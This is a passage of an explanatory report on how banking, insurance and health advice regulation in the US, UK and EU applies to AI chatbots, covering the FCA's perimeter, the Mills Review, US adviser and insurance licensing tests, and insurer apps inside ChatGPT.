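# How Banking, Insurance and Health Regulation Applies to AI Chatbots That Give Advice

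## The rules that already govern advice on money, insurance and health

Most countries restrict who may advise the public about investments, insurance and illness. A stockbroker has to register, an insurance agent and a doctor each need a licence, and all of them owe duties to the people they advise. Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules for human advisers. People now ask chatbots the same questions, such as whether to pay off a credit card before saving, whether a home policy covers a flooded cellar, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday. So far regulators have mostly applied the existing duties to chatbots and written few new ones.

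### LLM assistants and AI agents

An LLM assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers. A small change in wording can also change the answer. This procedure does not check sentences against the facts. Developers reduce errors with further training and by connecting the model to search engines or a firm's own documents, but the model can still produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, treats the variation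 in answers as a separate problem, because a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another and cannot do so if nobody can reconstruct the basis for the answer.

An LLM assistant leaves the action to the user, while an AI agent also acts on the user's behalf. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for the American brokerage firms that FINRA oversees, defines agents as programs that complete tasks for a user autonomously, planning and deciding without predefined rules. One product can be both. Mills gives the example of someone who asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The system is an assistant when it explains the policy and compares alternatives, and an agent when it later switches the customer to a better policy within limits they have set.

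### Why states regulate advice

Economists call advice a credence good, meaning that the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after buying it. A patient who recovers does not know whether the pill cured them, and an investor whose fund rose 6% does not know whether a sensible adviser would have picked a cheaper fund that rose 8%.

An adviser may also earn more from one answer than from another. Commissions are the familiar example. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) lists fee conflicts among the things US examiners will scrutinise at investment firms over the coming year. The harm can also take years to appear. In Britain in the late 1980s and early 1990s, salespeople persuaded large numbers of workers to leave their employers' pension schemes for personal pensions that left them worse off. Many learned of the loss long afterwards,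 and compensation ran to billions of pounds.

All of this applies to chatbots, though unevenly. A confident, well-written answer gives the user even less to judge by than a human adviser's manner does. Whether anyone is steering the user depends on how the provider makes money, and Mills expects referral arrangements and paid placement to develop.

Regulation also has a drawback that matters a great deal in the debate over chatbots. It helps make licensed advice expensive to provide, so few people get it. According to the Mills Review, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, 30% hold life or income protection insurance, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Regulation does not explain all of this, since many people would not seek advice at any price, but a free chatbot available at any hour plainly reaches people whom licensed advisers do not.

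### Who regulates what

No single body regulates advice in the United States or the United Kingdom. Federal agencies, the states and an industry body share the work in the United States. The United Kingdom has fewer bodies involved.

| Body | Country | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US | Securities markets, brokers and the larger investment advisers |
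| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | US | Brokerage firms and their staff, under SEC oversight |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | US | Federal consumer law on loans, cards, mortgages and bank accounts |
| Bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | US | The soundness of banks and their compliance with the law |
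| State insurance commissioners | US | Insurers, agents and the way they sell, state by state |
| National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) | US | Nothing directly; it drafts model rules that states may adopt |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | US | Drugs and medical devices, some software included |
| State medical boards | US | Doctors' licences and discipline |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | UK | How financial firms, insurers among them, treat customers and behave in markets |
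| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | UK | The financial soundness of banks and insurers |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | UK | Medicines and medical devices, some software included |

In the European Union, national regulators do most of the financial licensing, and three EU authorities, one each for securities, banking and insurance, coordinate their work. National authorities also enforce EU law on medical devices.

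In the US, the states mostly regulate insurance, so a company whose assistant sells it nationwide has to satisfy dozens of regulators. An NAIC model rule is not binding in a state until that state adopts it. Health law regulates tools separately from the people who use them. The FDA decides whether a device may be sold, while medical boards decide who may practise medicine. The UK divides the work similarly between the MHRA and the General Medical Council, which registers doctors. This division matters for an assistant that discusses symptoms, because it somewhat resembles both a device and a doctor.

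Each system also covers only some activities. In UK finance, "the perimeter" is the usual term for the legal line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend changes. Advice inside the perimeter is regulated advice, which only an authorised firm or person may give.

### The duties an adviser owes

A licence is permission to do a kind of work, and whoever grants it can take it away. An American broker must pass qualifying exams and register through FINRA before recommending shares to customers, and FINRA can permanently bar a dishonest broker from the industry.

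Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's needs, means and tolerance for risk. Suppose an insurance agent sells an 80-year-old an annuity (a contract that turns a lump sum into later income) with heavy charges for early withdrawal. If the agent knew the customer would need the cash for a care home next spring, the sale was unsuitable, even if the same annuity would suit a 60-year-old. The duty's legal name and strictness vary. American brokers answer to a "best interest" standard, investment advisers to a fiduciary duty, and doctors to a professional standard of care, but all of them have to find out about the person before giving advice.

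Disclosure means telling the customer the material facts, such as a conflict of interest or a limit on the service. A doctor who proposes an operation has to explain its risks and the alternatives before the patient consents. An investment adviser might have to disclose a higher fee on the firm's own funds. For chatbots, the facts to disclose also include that the adviser is a machine.

The duty to keep records covers both communications and the basis for the advice, so that a regulator or court can examine them later. Under SEC rules, a brokerage must keep its brokers' business emails and text messages for at least three years.

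A firm must supervise the people and systems that deal with customers in its name. FINRA Rule 3110 requires every member firm to run a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. In an ordinary branch, this means a qualified manager reviews a share of each broker's correspondence and looks into unusual trades.

These duties depend on one another. Suppose a retired teacher finds that her broker put half her savings into a fund that has since collapsed. The register shows who the broker was and which firm employed them. The emails and the account form show what the broker knew about her and what the broker told her. An arbitrator can then compare the recommendation with her circumstances and decide whether it suited her. If the branch manager never looked at the account, the firm has a second breach to answer for. Without the records or the firm, the suitability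 duty would be very hard to enforce. A chatbot cannot hold a licence or pay compensation, so these duties can be enforced only if a person or company owes them and is responsible for the chatbot.

### Technology-neutral rules

A rule is technology-neutral if it governs an activity regardless of the tool a firm uses. For example, a rule against misleading customers applies to a broker's letters, phone calls and chatbots alike. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applied this principle to generative AI, which includes large language models. It created no new requirements but reminded firms that the existing rules apply whether they build an AI system, buy it, or find it embedded in a product they already use. The standards for what a firm may tell the public also apply whether a person or a machine produces the message. FINRA also warned that generative AI could bear on virtually every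 area of a firm's obligations, depending on how the firm uses it.

The UK has taken the same approach. Mills writes that the FCA's perimeter depends on activities, so the FCA can regulate any firm that carries on a regulated activity, whether it is a bank, a technology company "or even a dentist". In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice with AI that added no requirements. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that month that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law. In November, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA said that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep all their regulatory obligations.

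The case for neutrality is strong where a licensed firm is involved. A firm cannot escape a duty by handing the conversation to software, and regulators do not have to rewrite the rules for each new generation of models. The industry also seems content with it. Mills received 140 written submissions and reports that respondents wanted clarity on how the existing system applies to AI, not changes to it. That is some evidence that the rules are workable, though firms that already hold licences and employ compliance staff have their own reasons to prefer the rules they know.

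Rules that are neutral in their wording, such as those on supervision, may still presuppose a human adviser. A manager who finds a strange recommendation in a broker's emails can ask the broker to explain it, and a broker who has been corrected will probably not repeat the mistake. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it need not match whatever produced the original answer, and a correction in one conversation does not by itself carry over to the next. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* cites a similar warning from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that regulators must keep asking whether technology-agnostic frameworks remain sufficient as AI grows more capable. Mills judges that these frameworks are sound while AI supports human decisions, but expects them to come under strain as people move from making each decision to approving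 or merely monitoring what an AI agent does.

### Firm-deployed and general-purpose assistants

Technology-neutral rules apply only to those they bind, so the treatment of a chatbot depends on who offers it and for what purpose. Suppose a woman of 58 asks whether she should move her pension into cash. If she asks in her pension provider's app, she is using a firm-deployed assistant, which a bank, broker, insurer or health provider offers under its own licence. The provider is responsible for what the assistant tells her, even if another company supplied the model. If she asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, she is using a general-purpose assistant, which its maker offers to the public for any use. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports the FCA's position that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically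 to give financial advice would probably fall within it. FINRA's rules have a similar limit because they bind only its member firms.

The two assistants may run on the same model and give her nearly the same answer, but her options differ if the answer is bad. As a customer of the pension provider, she has a complaints process and a regulated firm to pursue. She may have a claim against the maker of a general-purpose assistant under ordinary consumer law, but Mills notes that the Law Commission found the effectiveness of that law can depend on the context.

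Many people do not know that they have no formal route to recourse when a general-purpose AI tool gives them investment advice. In an FCA survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, only 40% answered this correctly when given such a scenario, and about 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. It is harder to say how many people are exposed. Among the April respondents who had carried out some financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mainly for information or suggestions. A smaller FCA survey in July, reported by EconoTimes, found that roughly four in five less-experienced investors had turned to AI for investing help, but it covered only 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who already held investments or were considering them. The April figure is therefore the better guide to the whole population, though the July figure may indicate where it is heading.

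Mills reports that regulated firms complain the split penalises them, because the rules keep them from offering the personal recommendations that an unregulated assistant gives freely. Others respond that those assistants reach people who would otherwise get no help, and that a licensing requirement might take that help away. The legal basis for the split is also disputed. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's view of general-purpose tools deserves serious scrutiny. Mills asked the FCA to consider a review of such tools within three to six months of July 2026. By September the FCA was weighing whether the regulatory perimeter needs to expand, as Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*.

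## When a chatbot's answer about money counts as regulated advice

A chatbot's maker needs permission to advise only if the chatbot's answers amount to regulated advice. British and American law both regulate tailored recommendations to buy or sell a named share, but not plain information. They differ on the cases in between, which include many conversations about money with LLM assistants.

### The British tests

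In the UK, the Regulated Activities Order 2001 mainly determines which financial activities are regulated, as the FCA told a business that had sought informal advice from the DRCF (2025), a forum of British regulators with digital responsibilities. Article 53 of the Order covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Stating a fund's annual charge only gives information, because it expresses no view on whether to buy. Saying that shares tend to beat cash over twenty years is advice in the everyday sense, but anyone may say it because it concerns no particular investment. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also requires the adviser to be acting by way of business, so it doesn't cover informal advice from a knowledgeable relative.

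Since January 2018, a narrower test has applied to most FCA-authorised firms. They give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, which is one that they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances, and do not address solely to the public. Anyone without authorisation is still subject to the wider wording of Article 53. An authorised broker can therefore publish the view that a named fund is good value without giving regulated advice, while an unauthorised business that publishes the same view may be breaking the law. The makers of general-purpose assistants generally have no permission to advise, so the wider wording generally applies to them.

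Guidance is the usual name for help that stops short of regulated advice. Mills describes it as giving information or narrowing the options without making a personalised recommendation. For example, a pension company gives guidance when it explains to a 60-year-old customer how an annuity differs from drawing an income from their pension fund, and which questions might help them choose.

Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer targeted support on pensions and investments. A firm first describes a group of customers with shared characteristics, such as people who hold several years' spending in cash and no investments. It then prepares a suggestion and offers it to customers who match. The firm does not examine the rest of a customer's finances, as a full adviser would. A language model could sort customers into groups and explain the suggestion in plain words. If it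 began adjusting the suggestion to each customer's replies, the firm would be moving towards making personal recommendations, which carry additional duties.

Advice on a particular mortgage is a separate regulated activity, and so is advising a borrower on how to pay off a debt under a credit agreement, which may include an answer about a user's own credit card. Advice on choosing between ordinary savings accounts falls outside Article 53 because a bank deposit is not one of the investments it covers. Insurance has separate rules, covered in the next section.

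### The American tests

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The SEC's staff interpreted this definition broadly in 1987. Under that interpretation, compensation can be any economic benefit, and the client need not pay a separate fee for the advice. People are in the business if they hold themselves out as advisers, make a definable charge for advice, or give specific advice on more than rare occasions. Specific advice includes advice on a category of securities, such as mutual funds or medical technology shares, or on what percentage of someone's money to put in each.

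The Investment Advisers Act exempts the publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The leading case on this exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an advisory business until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after criminal convictions that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. His newsletters offered his own commentary and not paid promotion, anyone could subscribe, and he did not time the issues to particular market events. The Court also stressed that his dealings with subscribers were "entirely impersonal". It concluded that Congress wrote the Act for person-to-person relationships in which an adviser attends to a client's own affairs.

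Three justices reached the same result for a different reason. They thought Lowe was an adviser under the Act, but that the First Amendment barred the government from licensing what he said to the general public. In their view, the government may require a licence from someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand". In *SEC v. Park* (2000), the SEC sued an internet stock picker known as Tokyo Joe, who advised paying subscribers through a chat room and by email. He relied on *Lowe*, but a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case.

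A separate test applies to brokers, whose best-interest duty begins when they make a recommendation. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has given that word a fixed definition. They ask whether a customer could reasonably take the message as a call to action, and the more closely it is tailored to one customer, the more likely they are to treat it as a recommendation. FINRA's predecessor applied this test to websites in 2001. A broker does not make a recommendation just by letting customers search a library of research, but it does if its online tool collects a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and then displays specific securities to buy. An LLM assistant in a broker's app can closely resemble such a tool.

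### One question put five ways

The table applies these tests to five versions of a question about index funds, which copy a market index and hold every share in it. Each entry assumes the chatbot gives the user what they asked for.

| The user asks | UK, provider without authorisation | UK, authorised investment firm | US, Advisers Act | US, broker's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
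| What is an index fund? | Information | Information | Not advice | No |
| Are index funds good for long-term savers? | Generic, so unregulated | Generic, so unregulated | Advice on a category of securities, unless the publisher's exclusion applies | Usually no |
| Is Fund X a good buy? | Regulated, if by way of business | Not regulated advice, since it is not personal | Advice, unless the publisher's exclusion applies | Depends how strongly the answer urges a purchase |
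| I am 35 and won't need this £20,000 for ten years. What should I do with it? | Unregulated while the answer names no product | Guidance or targeted support, until the firm recommends a product for this person | Advice, and hard to call impersonal | Probably, as an investment strategy |
| Here are my accounts. What should I sell today? | Regulated, if by way of business | Personal recommendation | Advice | Yes |

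British law regulates advice about money only when it concerns a named product. This rule is easy to apply and leaves people free to talk about money in general terms, but it produces a strange result for the 35-year-old. An unlicensed provider may advise them on whether to put the £20,000 into shares at all, but not on which of several similar funds to pick, even though the first choice will probably matter more to them. American law defines advice more broadly and then excludes impersonal advice, mainly to protect publishing. A newsletter would have a much stronger claim to that exclusion than a chatbot, even if both published the same sentence about index funds.

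Whether a chatbot gives regulated advice depends on its answer, so even a harmless question can lead to it. A chatbot asked to define an index fund may add that Fund X is a good one to start with. Because chatbots generate text partly at random, two users can ask the same question and only one of them might receive regulated advice. A developer can estimate how often this happens by testing its model on thousands of prompts, but it cannot sort questions into safe and unsafe ones in advance, as a firm might in a call-centre script.

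### Whether general-purpose assistants already need authorisation

The FCA's published position is that answers from general-purpose chatbots don't count as regulated advice. According to the notes to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, these tools respond to many kinds of prompt but "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". Fatchett, a lawyer, tested this position by asking a selection of widely available models for specific financial advice, though he acknowledges "genuine legal complications". The case against the FCA's position can draw on three premises: the assistant tailors its answer to the user, the answer advises on a particular investment, and the company behind the assistant is acting by way of business. Only the last two are essential for a company without authorisation, though tailoring makes it harder to pass the answer off as general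 information. If those two hold, the company is committing a criminal offence by advising without authorisation.

There is good evidence that chatbots tailor their answers about money to the user. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, the survey behind the Mills Review, found that 61% of the people who used AI for everyday money tasks asked it to suggest what they should do, based on information they supplied. About a quarter uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. A chatbot's maker could object that a language model does not consider anyone's circumstances as a human adviser does, and that users are told its answers are not financial advice.

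In *Re Market Wizard Systems* (1998), the High Court treated a company as giving investment advice when it sold software that generated buy and sell signals for options, so advice can come from a program. A disclaimer may stop a firm from presenting a recommendation as suitable, but a recommendation based on the person's circumstances still counts as a personal recommendation. Article 53 does not require advice to be tailored, so a maker that showed its chatbot's answer was not a personal recommendation would still need another argument to fall outside the article.

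Whether the answer concerns a particular investment varies between conversations. Models often reply in generalities, and a maker can train its model to decline to name products. That is a complete defence for answers that name no product, but not for any answer that recommends a named fund, so a company with a very large number of users would need its model to avoid such recommendations very reliably.

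Some harmful answers about money probably don't count as regulated advice. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a report in The Guardian that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the annual limit is £20,000. A user who followed that answer would break the tax rules. But the mistake would probably fall outside Article 53, even if every chatbot maker held a licence, because an annual allowance is not a particular investment.

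The makers' best defence is the business test. Under British law, an investment activity is regulated only if a person carries on the business of engaging in it, which is a stricter test than whether they are paid. The FCA's guidance lists factors including how continuous and how commercial the activity is, its scale, and its proportion to the rest of what the person does. A general-purpose assistant answers questions about money continuously, on a large scale, and partly for paying subscribers. But those questions are a small share of its work, and people don't subscribe to ChatGPT the way they would hire a stockbroker. The Order also exempts periodicals and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is not to give investment advice. A maker could try to rely on this exemption, although a private answer to one user is not much like a periodical.

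The wording of the Order supports a stronger argument against the FCA than the regulator's short explanation suggests. The FCA relies on what the tools are for, but Article 53 is about what someone does, and purpose matters mainly under the business test. The FCA's position is defensible on that test today, but would become harder to defend if a maker sold a money-management feature or took a fee for sending users to a fund. Mills notes that some financial firms have already built their own apps into ChatGPT.

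There is also a practical reason for caution. If the FCA announced that these assistants were giving regulated advice, their makers would probably block questions about investments, at least at first. Many of the users who lost that help would not hire an adviser instead.

The wording of the Advisers Act is, if anything, less favourable to chatbot makers. Subscriptions are compensation, and under the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation, a person who gives specific advice on more than rare occasions is in the business of advising. The publisher's exclusion remains, but a reply written for one user from that user's own facts is very different from the newsletter in Lowe v. SEC. A maker would do better to argue that it is in the business of selling software, or that the First Amendment protects its model's output. Courts have not settled how either argument applies to a language model.

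Most small advisers register with a state, but an adviser that works through an interactive website can register with the SEC whatever its size. In March 2024 the SEC tightened the conditions. The website must operate at all times and serve more than one client, and its software must produce the advice from personal information that each client enters. The SEC also stopped allowing these advisers to advise a few clients by other means. The conditions describe a chatbot fairly well, but the rule only decides where an adviser registers and does not bring in a company that denies being one. The SEC has also been reluctant to add new duties. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in the predictive technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Its first AI cases against advisers concerned false claims about the technology, which fall under the duty of disclosure.

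### The Mills Review and its consumer research

Mills is less concerned with whether today's assistants break the law than with how much influence they have while staying outside it. The review places AI on an "autonomy spectrum" according to the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The line between advice and guidance works well while the human is an operator or collaborator and the AI explains things and helps to plan. It becomes harder to apply when the human is a consultant, meaning that the AI recommends and the human decides. The regulatory perimeter also starts to come under strain at that point, because personalised recommendations resemble regulated activity but may still fall outside it.

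The tests for regulated advice are hard to apply to chatbots partly because the tests suit separate events, such as a meeting where a human adviser makes a recommendation and records the date. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could steer someone towards a fund over several weeks without any single answer counting as a recommendation.

The Review also addresses the complaint that regulated firms are at a disadvantage. UKCFA, the trade body for crowdfunding platforms, argues that responsible firms risk losing investors to unregulated services that are faster, more confident and more appealing. It adds that investors mostly choose services by accessibility and pay little attention to regulation. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a policy adviser at PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers,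 also asks for a level playing field.

These bodies represent firms that compete with the chatbots. The law allows their members to make personal recommendations if they hold the right permission and meet the suitability duty, which costs money. Article 53 is more lenient to authorised firms than to anyone else, and the disadvantage these bodies describe comes from the FCA's view that the article does not cover the chatbots' makers at all. Still, a bank that has to find out about a customer before recommending a fund is competing with an assistant that can answer at once. Relaxing the bank's duties to make the competition more equal would help the bank more than the customer.

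Yonder ran the FCA's April survey online. Respondents needed a day-to-day bank account, which 98% of UK adults have, and Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and ability to use the internet. An online panel may still over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. The figure that 9% of consumers use traditional advice comes from the FCA's separate Financial Lives survey of May 2024.

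The finding that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice combines two answers to a Yonder survey question about whether tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice. Only 1% chose "completely reliable" and 25% "somewhat reliable", while 36% called the tools unreliable. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% found them reliable. Because the question combined information with advice, it cannot show how many people would act on a recommendation. Of those who used AI when choosing investments, 78% compared its answer with other sources and 18% followed its suggestion.

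Yonder also asked what people could do if something went wrong after a general-purpose tool had advised them on investments. Of those surveyed, 40% knew that they had no right to complain to the provider or the Financial Ombudsman Service, 39% did not know, and 21% wrongly thought they could complain to one or both. Among people who used AI for personal finance, who are the most likely to need a remedy, 41% made that mistake. In the FCA's smaller July survey, 44% thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

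People also use AI most where bad advice is expensive. Roughly a third of those shopping for pensions or investments used it, as did nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. Debt advisers and consumer groups told Mills that some clients had first received wrong information from a general-purpose assistant, and that advisers then had to guide them back to safer options.

Mills asked the FCA to consider reviewing general-purpose tools within three to six months. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in conversation, how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool, and when an AI-led exchange becomes a financial promotion or an arrangement of a deal. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or leave the rules as they are. Mills also points to a middle option, the Designated Activities Regime, which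 lets the Treasury subject a particular activity to FCA rules without making the company obtain full authorisation. That might suit a general-purpose assistant better than either full authorisation or no regulation. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told International Adviser that Mills was not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech.

### What the FCA has done since July 2026

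In a March 2026 perimeter report, published before Mills reported, the FCA identified where its boundaries were under pressure. Sheldon (2026) covered that report in *FCA's AI Approach Makes Finance Advisers' Calls Harder*. The FCA's response to Mills has been friendly and cautious. When the Review came out, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and called the existing approach, which relies on principles and outcomes, critical to keeping pace with change.

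The fullest reply came on 19 October from Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. According to EconoTimes, Rusu said the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu also asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice, but the FCA set no deadline. A disclaimer could correct people's mistaken belief that they have a right to compensation, if they read it, but it would not give them that right. Advice with a disclaimer would also still be advice under Article 53.

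Three days later Professional Adviser reported that the FCA had refused to advocate a change in the law. Only the Treasury can change the perimeter, so unless the FCA alters its position, any perimeter review is more likely to lead to new guidance or no change than to a change in the law. Guidance could matter a good deal, because the makers' best defence depends on a business test, and the FCA has never explained in detail how that test applies to chatbots. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but it covers products that act for customers, not ordinary chat.

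The FCA has finalised rules that make it easier for licensed firms to give advice of limited scope on pensions and savings, and has issued a joint statement with the Ombudsman (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). The rules take effect on 2 June 2027. A bank's chatbot might then advise on one decision, such as whether to raise a pension contribution, at a lower cost than a full review of the customer's finances. The bank would still be giving regulated advice and would be responsible for it.

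## When a chatbot is selling or advising on insurance

Insurance licensing covers selling as well as advice, so a company can need a licence even if its chatbot never recommends anything. This began to matter in practice in February 2026, when insurers and insurance agencies started putting their own quoting apps inside ChatGPT. Each app is a firm-deployed assistant running inside a general-purpose one, so two companies with very different legal duties take part in the same conversation.

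### Sell, solicit and negotiate

Every US state requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. The usual definitions come from the NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), in which a "producer" is an agent or broker:

- Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money, by any means, on an insurer's behalf.
- Soliciting means attempting to sell insurance, or "asking or urging" someone to apply to a particular company for a particular kind of insurance.
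- Negotiating means discussing the benefits, terms or conditions of a particular contract directly with a buyer or possible buyer, or advising them on it. It counts only if the person doing so also sells insurance or obtains it from insurers for buyers.

Suppose a driver looking at a quote on an insurance agency's website asks the site's assistant whether a $1,000 deductible (the part of a loss she pays herself) is sensible. If the assistant replies that $500 would suit her better, it has advised a possible buyer on the terms of a particular contract. Because the agency sells insurance, this advice counts as negotiation and the agency needs a licence, which it will normally have.

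A chatbot cannot hold an insurance licence, because the Model Act licenses only individuals and business entities. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Insurify, an online agency, says its technology scored 100% on the licensing exam, but passing the exam does not make software eligible for a licence. In states that license businesses, the agency must name a licensed producer responsible for its compliance.

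Unlike an agency, an insurer needs no producer licence under the Act, but its employees do if they sell to the public. An insurer's telephone salesperson must therefore pass an exam, while an app that holds the same conversation in the insurer's name seems to fall under the insurer's exemption. The state can still punish the insurer for what the app tells people, but it would not check the app's competence as it does the salesperson's.

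### When a general-purpose assistant names a policy

Makers of general-purpose assistants do not ordinarily sell insurance or obtain it for buyers, so their products can discuss a policy in great detail without meeting the legal definition of negotiating. Soliciting is the greater risk for them because its definition does not require selling or obtaining insurance.

In *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, lawyers at Husch Blackwell described an experiment with a popular assistant, which they called unscientific. They posed as a driver in Austin, Texas, who worked from home and owned a 2021 BMW X3, and asked what car insurance to get. The assistant gave average prices, listed companies to approach for quotes and suggested a comparison tool. The lawyers likened this reply to articles in Forbes and NerdWallet. They then asked the assistant to act as their personal insurance agent. It accepted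 and recommended a named policy with specific coverage amounts and deductibles. It also estimated the premium at $75 to $110 a month, told them where to get the quote and offered to help with the form.

The first reply looks like publishing. The second comes close to the literal definition of soliciting, since it directed one person to a particular policy from a particular company. The assistant's maker could reply that the user demanded a recommendation, that no insurer had paid for it, and that soliciting ordinarily means seeking business for somebody. These are good arguments when the answer is unpaid. The maker might also point to a drafting note in the Model Act, under which lawyers, accountants and financial planners don't solicit when they give general insurance advice alongside their own services, though a recommendation of a named policy is hard to call general.

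Husch Blackwell illustrated the definitions with Arizona's statute, but the imaginary driver lived in Texas, where the law is broader. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) lists the acts that only a licensed agent may perform there, including receiving an application, collecting a premium and "otherwise aiding in the transaction" of an insurer's business. An assistant that guides a user through an insurer's quote form is arguably aiding that business, even if it never urges the user to apply.

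### Insurance distribution in Europe and the UK

The nearest European concept is insurance distribution, which under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 includes advising on, proposing, preparing and concluding insurance contracts. It also covers websites that rank or compare policies, or filter them by the customer's own criteria, if the customer can then buy one directly or indirectly through the site. A company that only supplies information about policies, and takes no further step to help the customer buy, is not covered. To count as an intermediary, a company must also act for remuneration, which can be a commission or other economic benefit.

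UK law has kept most of this scheme. British firms distinguish an advised sale, in which the firm makes a personal recommendation, from a non-advised sale, in which it gives information and the customer chooses. Firms normally need FCA authorisation for both, and in either case the policy must be consistent with the customer's demands and needs. Price comparison sites usually make non-advised sales.

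FinTech Global's *Go.Compare launches insurance app on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users can now compare car, van and home policies inside ChatGPT and re-run the quotes after changing their details. On an ordinary comparison site, the customer sorts a table, and the firm decides in advance what every page contains. In a chat, the customer can ask which of three policies is best for someone with a long commute. If the app picks one on that basis, the sale starts to look advised. A firm that wants to keep its sales non-advised therefore has to control how a language model answers a question that customers are likely to ask.

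The American definitions have no separate category for non-advised sales, so an agency needs the same licence whether it recommends a policy or sells the one the customer picked. The Model Act's definition of soliciting also does not require payment, so an unpaid suggestion from ChatGPT is more likely to be a licensing problem in the US than in Britain or the EU.

### The insurance apps inside ChatGPT

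OpenAI approved the first insurance apps for ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Insurify and Tuio, a Spanish company, were each reported as the first. Carrier Management (2026) searched the app directory that month and found apps from both, along with one from the credit bureau Experian. A dozen more were awaiting approval, according to *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026). Two American insurers later announced apps, Liberty Mutual in May (*App in ChatGPT allows users to get an accurate auto insurance quote*, 2026) and Plymouth Rock in July (Plymouth Rock, 2026).

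| App | Company behind it | What the user gets in the chat | Where the sale is completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurify | Agency with licences in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. | At first, estimates for car insurance; since an upgrade in summer 2026, real quotes in 11 states | The insurer's website or Insurify's own agency |
| Tuio | Licensed Spanish distributor | An outline of a home policy and an estimated price, neither of them binding | Tuio's website |
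| Experian | Licensed agency that belongs to Experian | Car insurance estimates based on a ZIP code | Experian's website |
| Liberty Mutual | Insurer | A car insurance quote, in seven states at launch | Liberty Mutual's website |
| Plymouth Rock | Insurer | A home insurance quote, in six states | Through a "Continue to purchase" button |

In the first four, the customer leaves the chat before any insurer is bound to cover them. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* may be one reason, since they appear to bar developers from carrying out financial transactions through the service. This may change. Rosanes reports that customers of the French broker APRIL can already get a quote for vehicle insurance and buy the policy in the same flow. Experian plans to let users move towards binding cover within ChatGPT, according to ProgramBusiness' *Experian Launches Insurance Marketplace App on ChatGPT*. Tuio has similar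 plans, according to EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT*.

British insurers have mostly followed the American pattern. Aviva launched a ChatGPT app in the spring and added life insurance in June (Hughes, 2026, *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app*). In October Ageas launched one for its esure brand, in which drivers answer questions in ChatGPT, then click through to esure's website to buy (Simms, 2026, *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*).

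### One quote, step by step

Insurify's *Real-Time Car Insurance Quotes, Now in ChatGPT* describes the quote process from start to finish. A driver in Ohio, one of the 11 states, can serve as an example.

A customer installs the Insurify plugin in ChatGPT and types a request that begins with "@Insurify". Over several messages, she gives details about herself, her car, her previous insurance and the cover she wants, instead of filling in the usual online form. ChatGPT's language model interprets her replies, and once she consents, the details go to Insurify.

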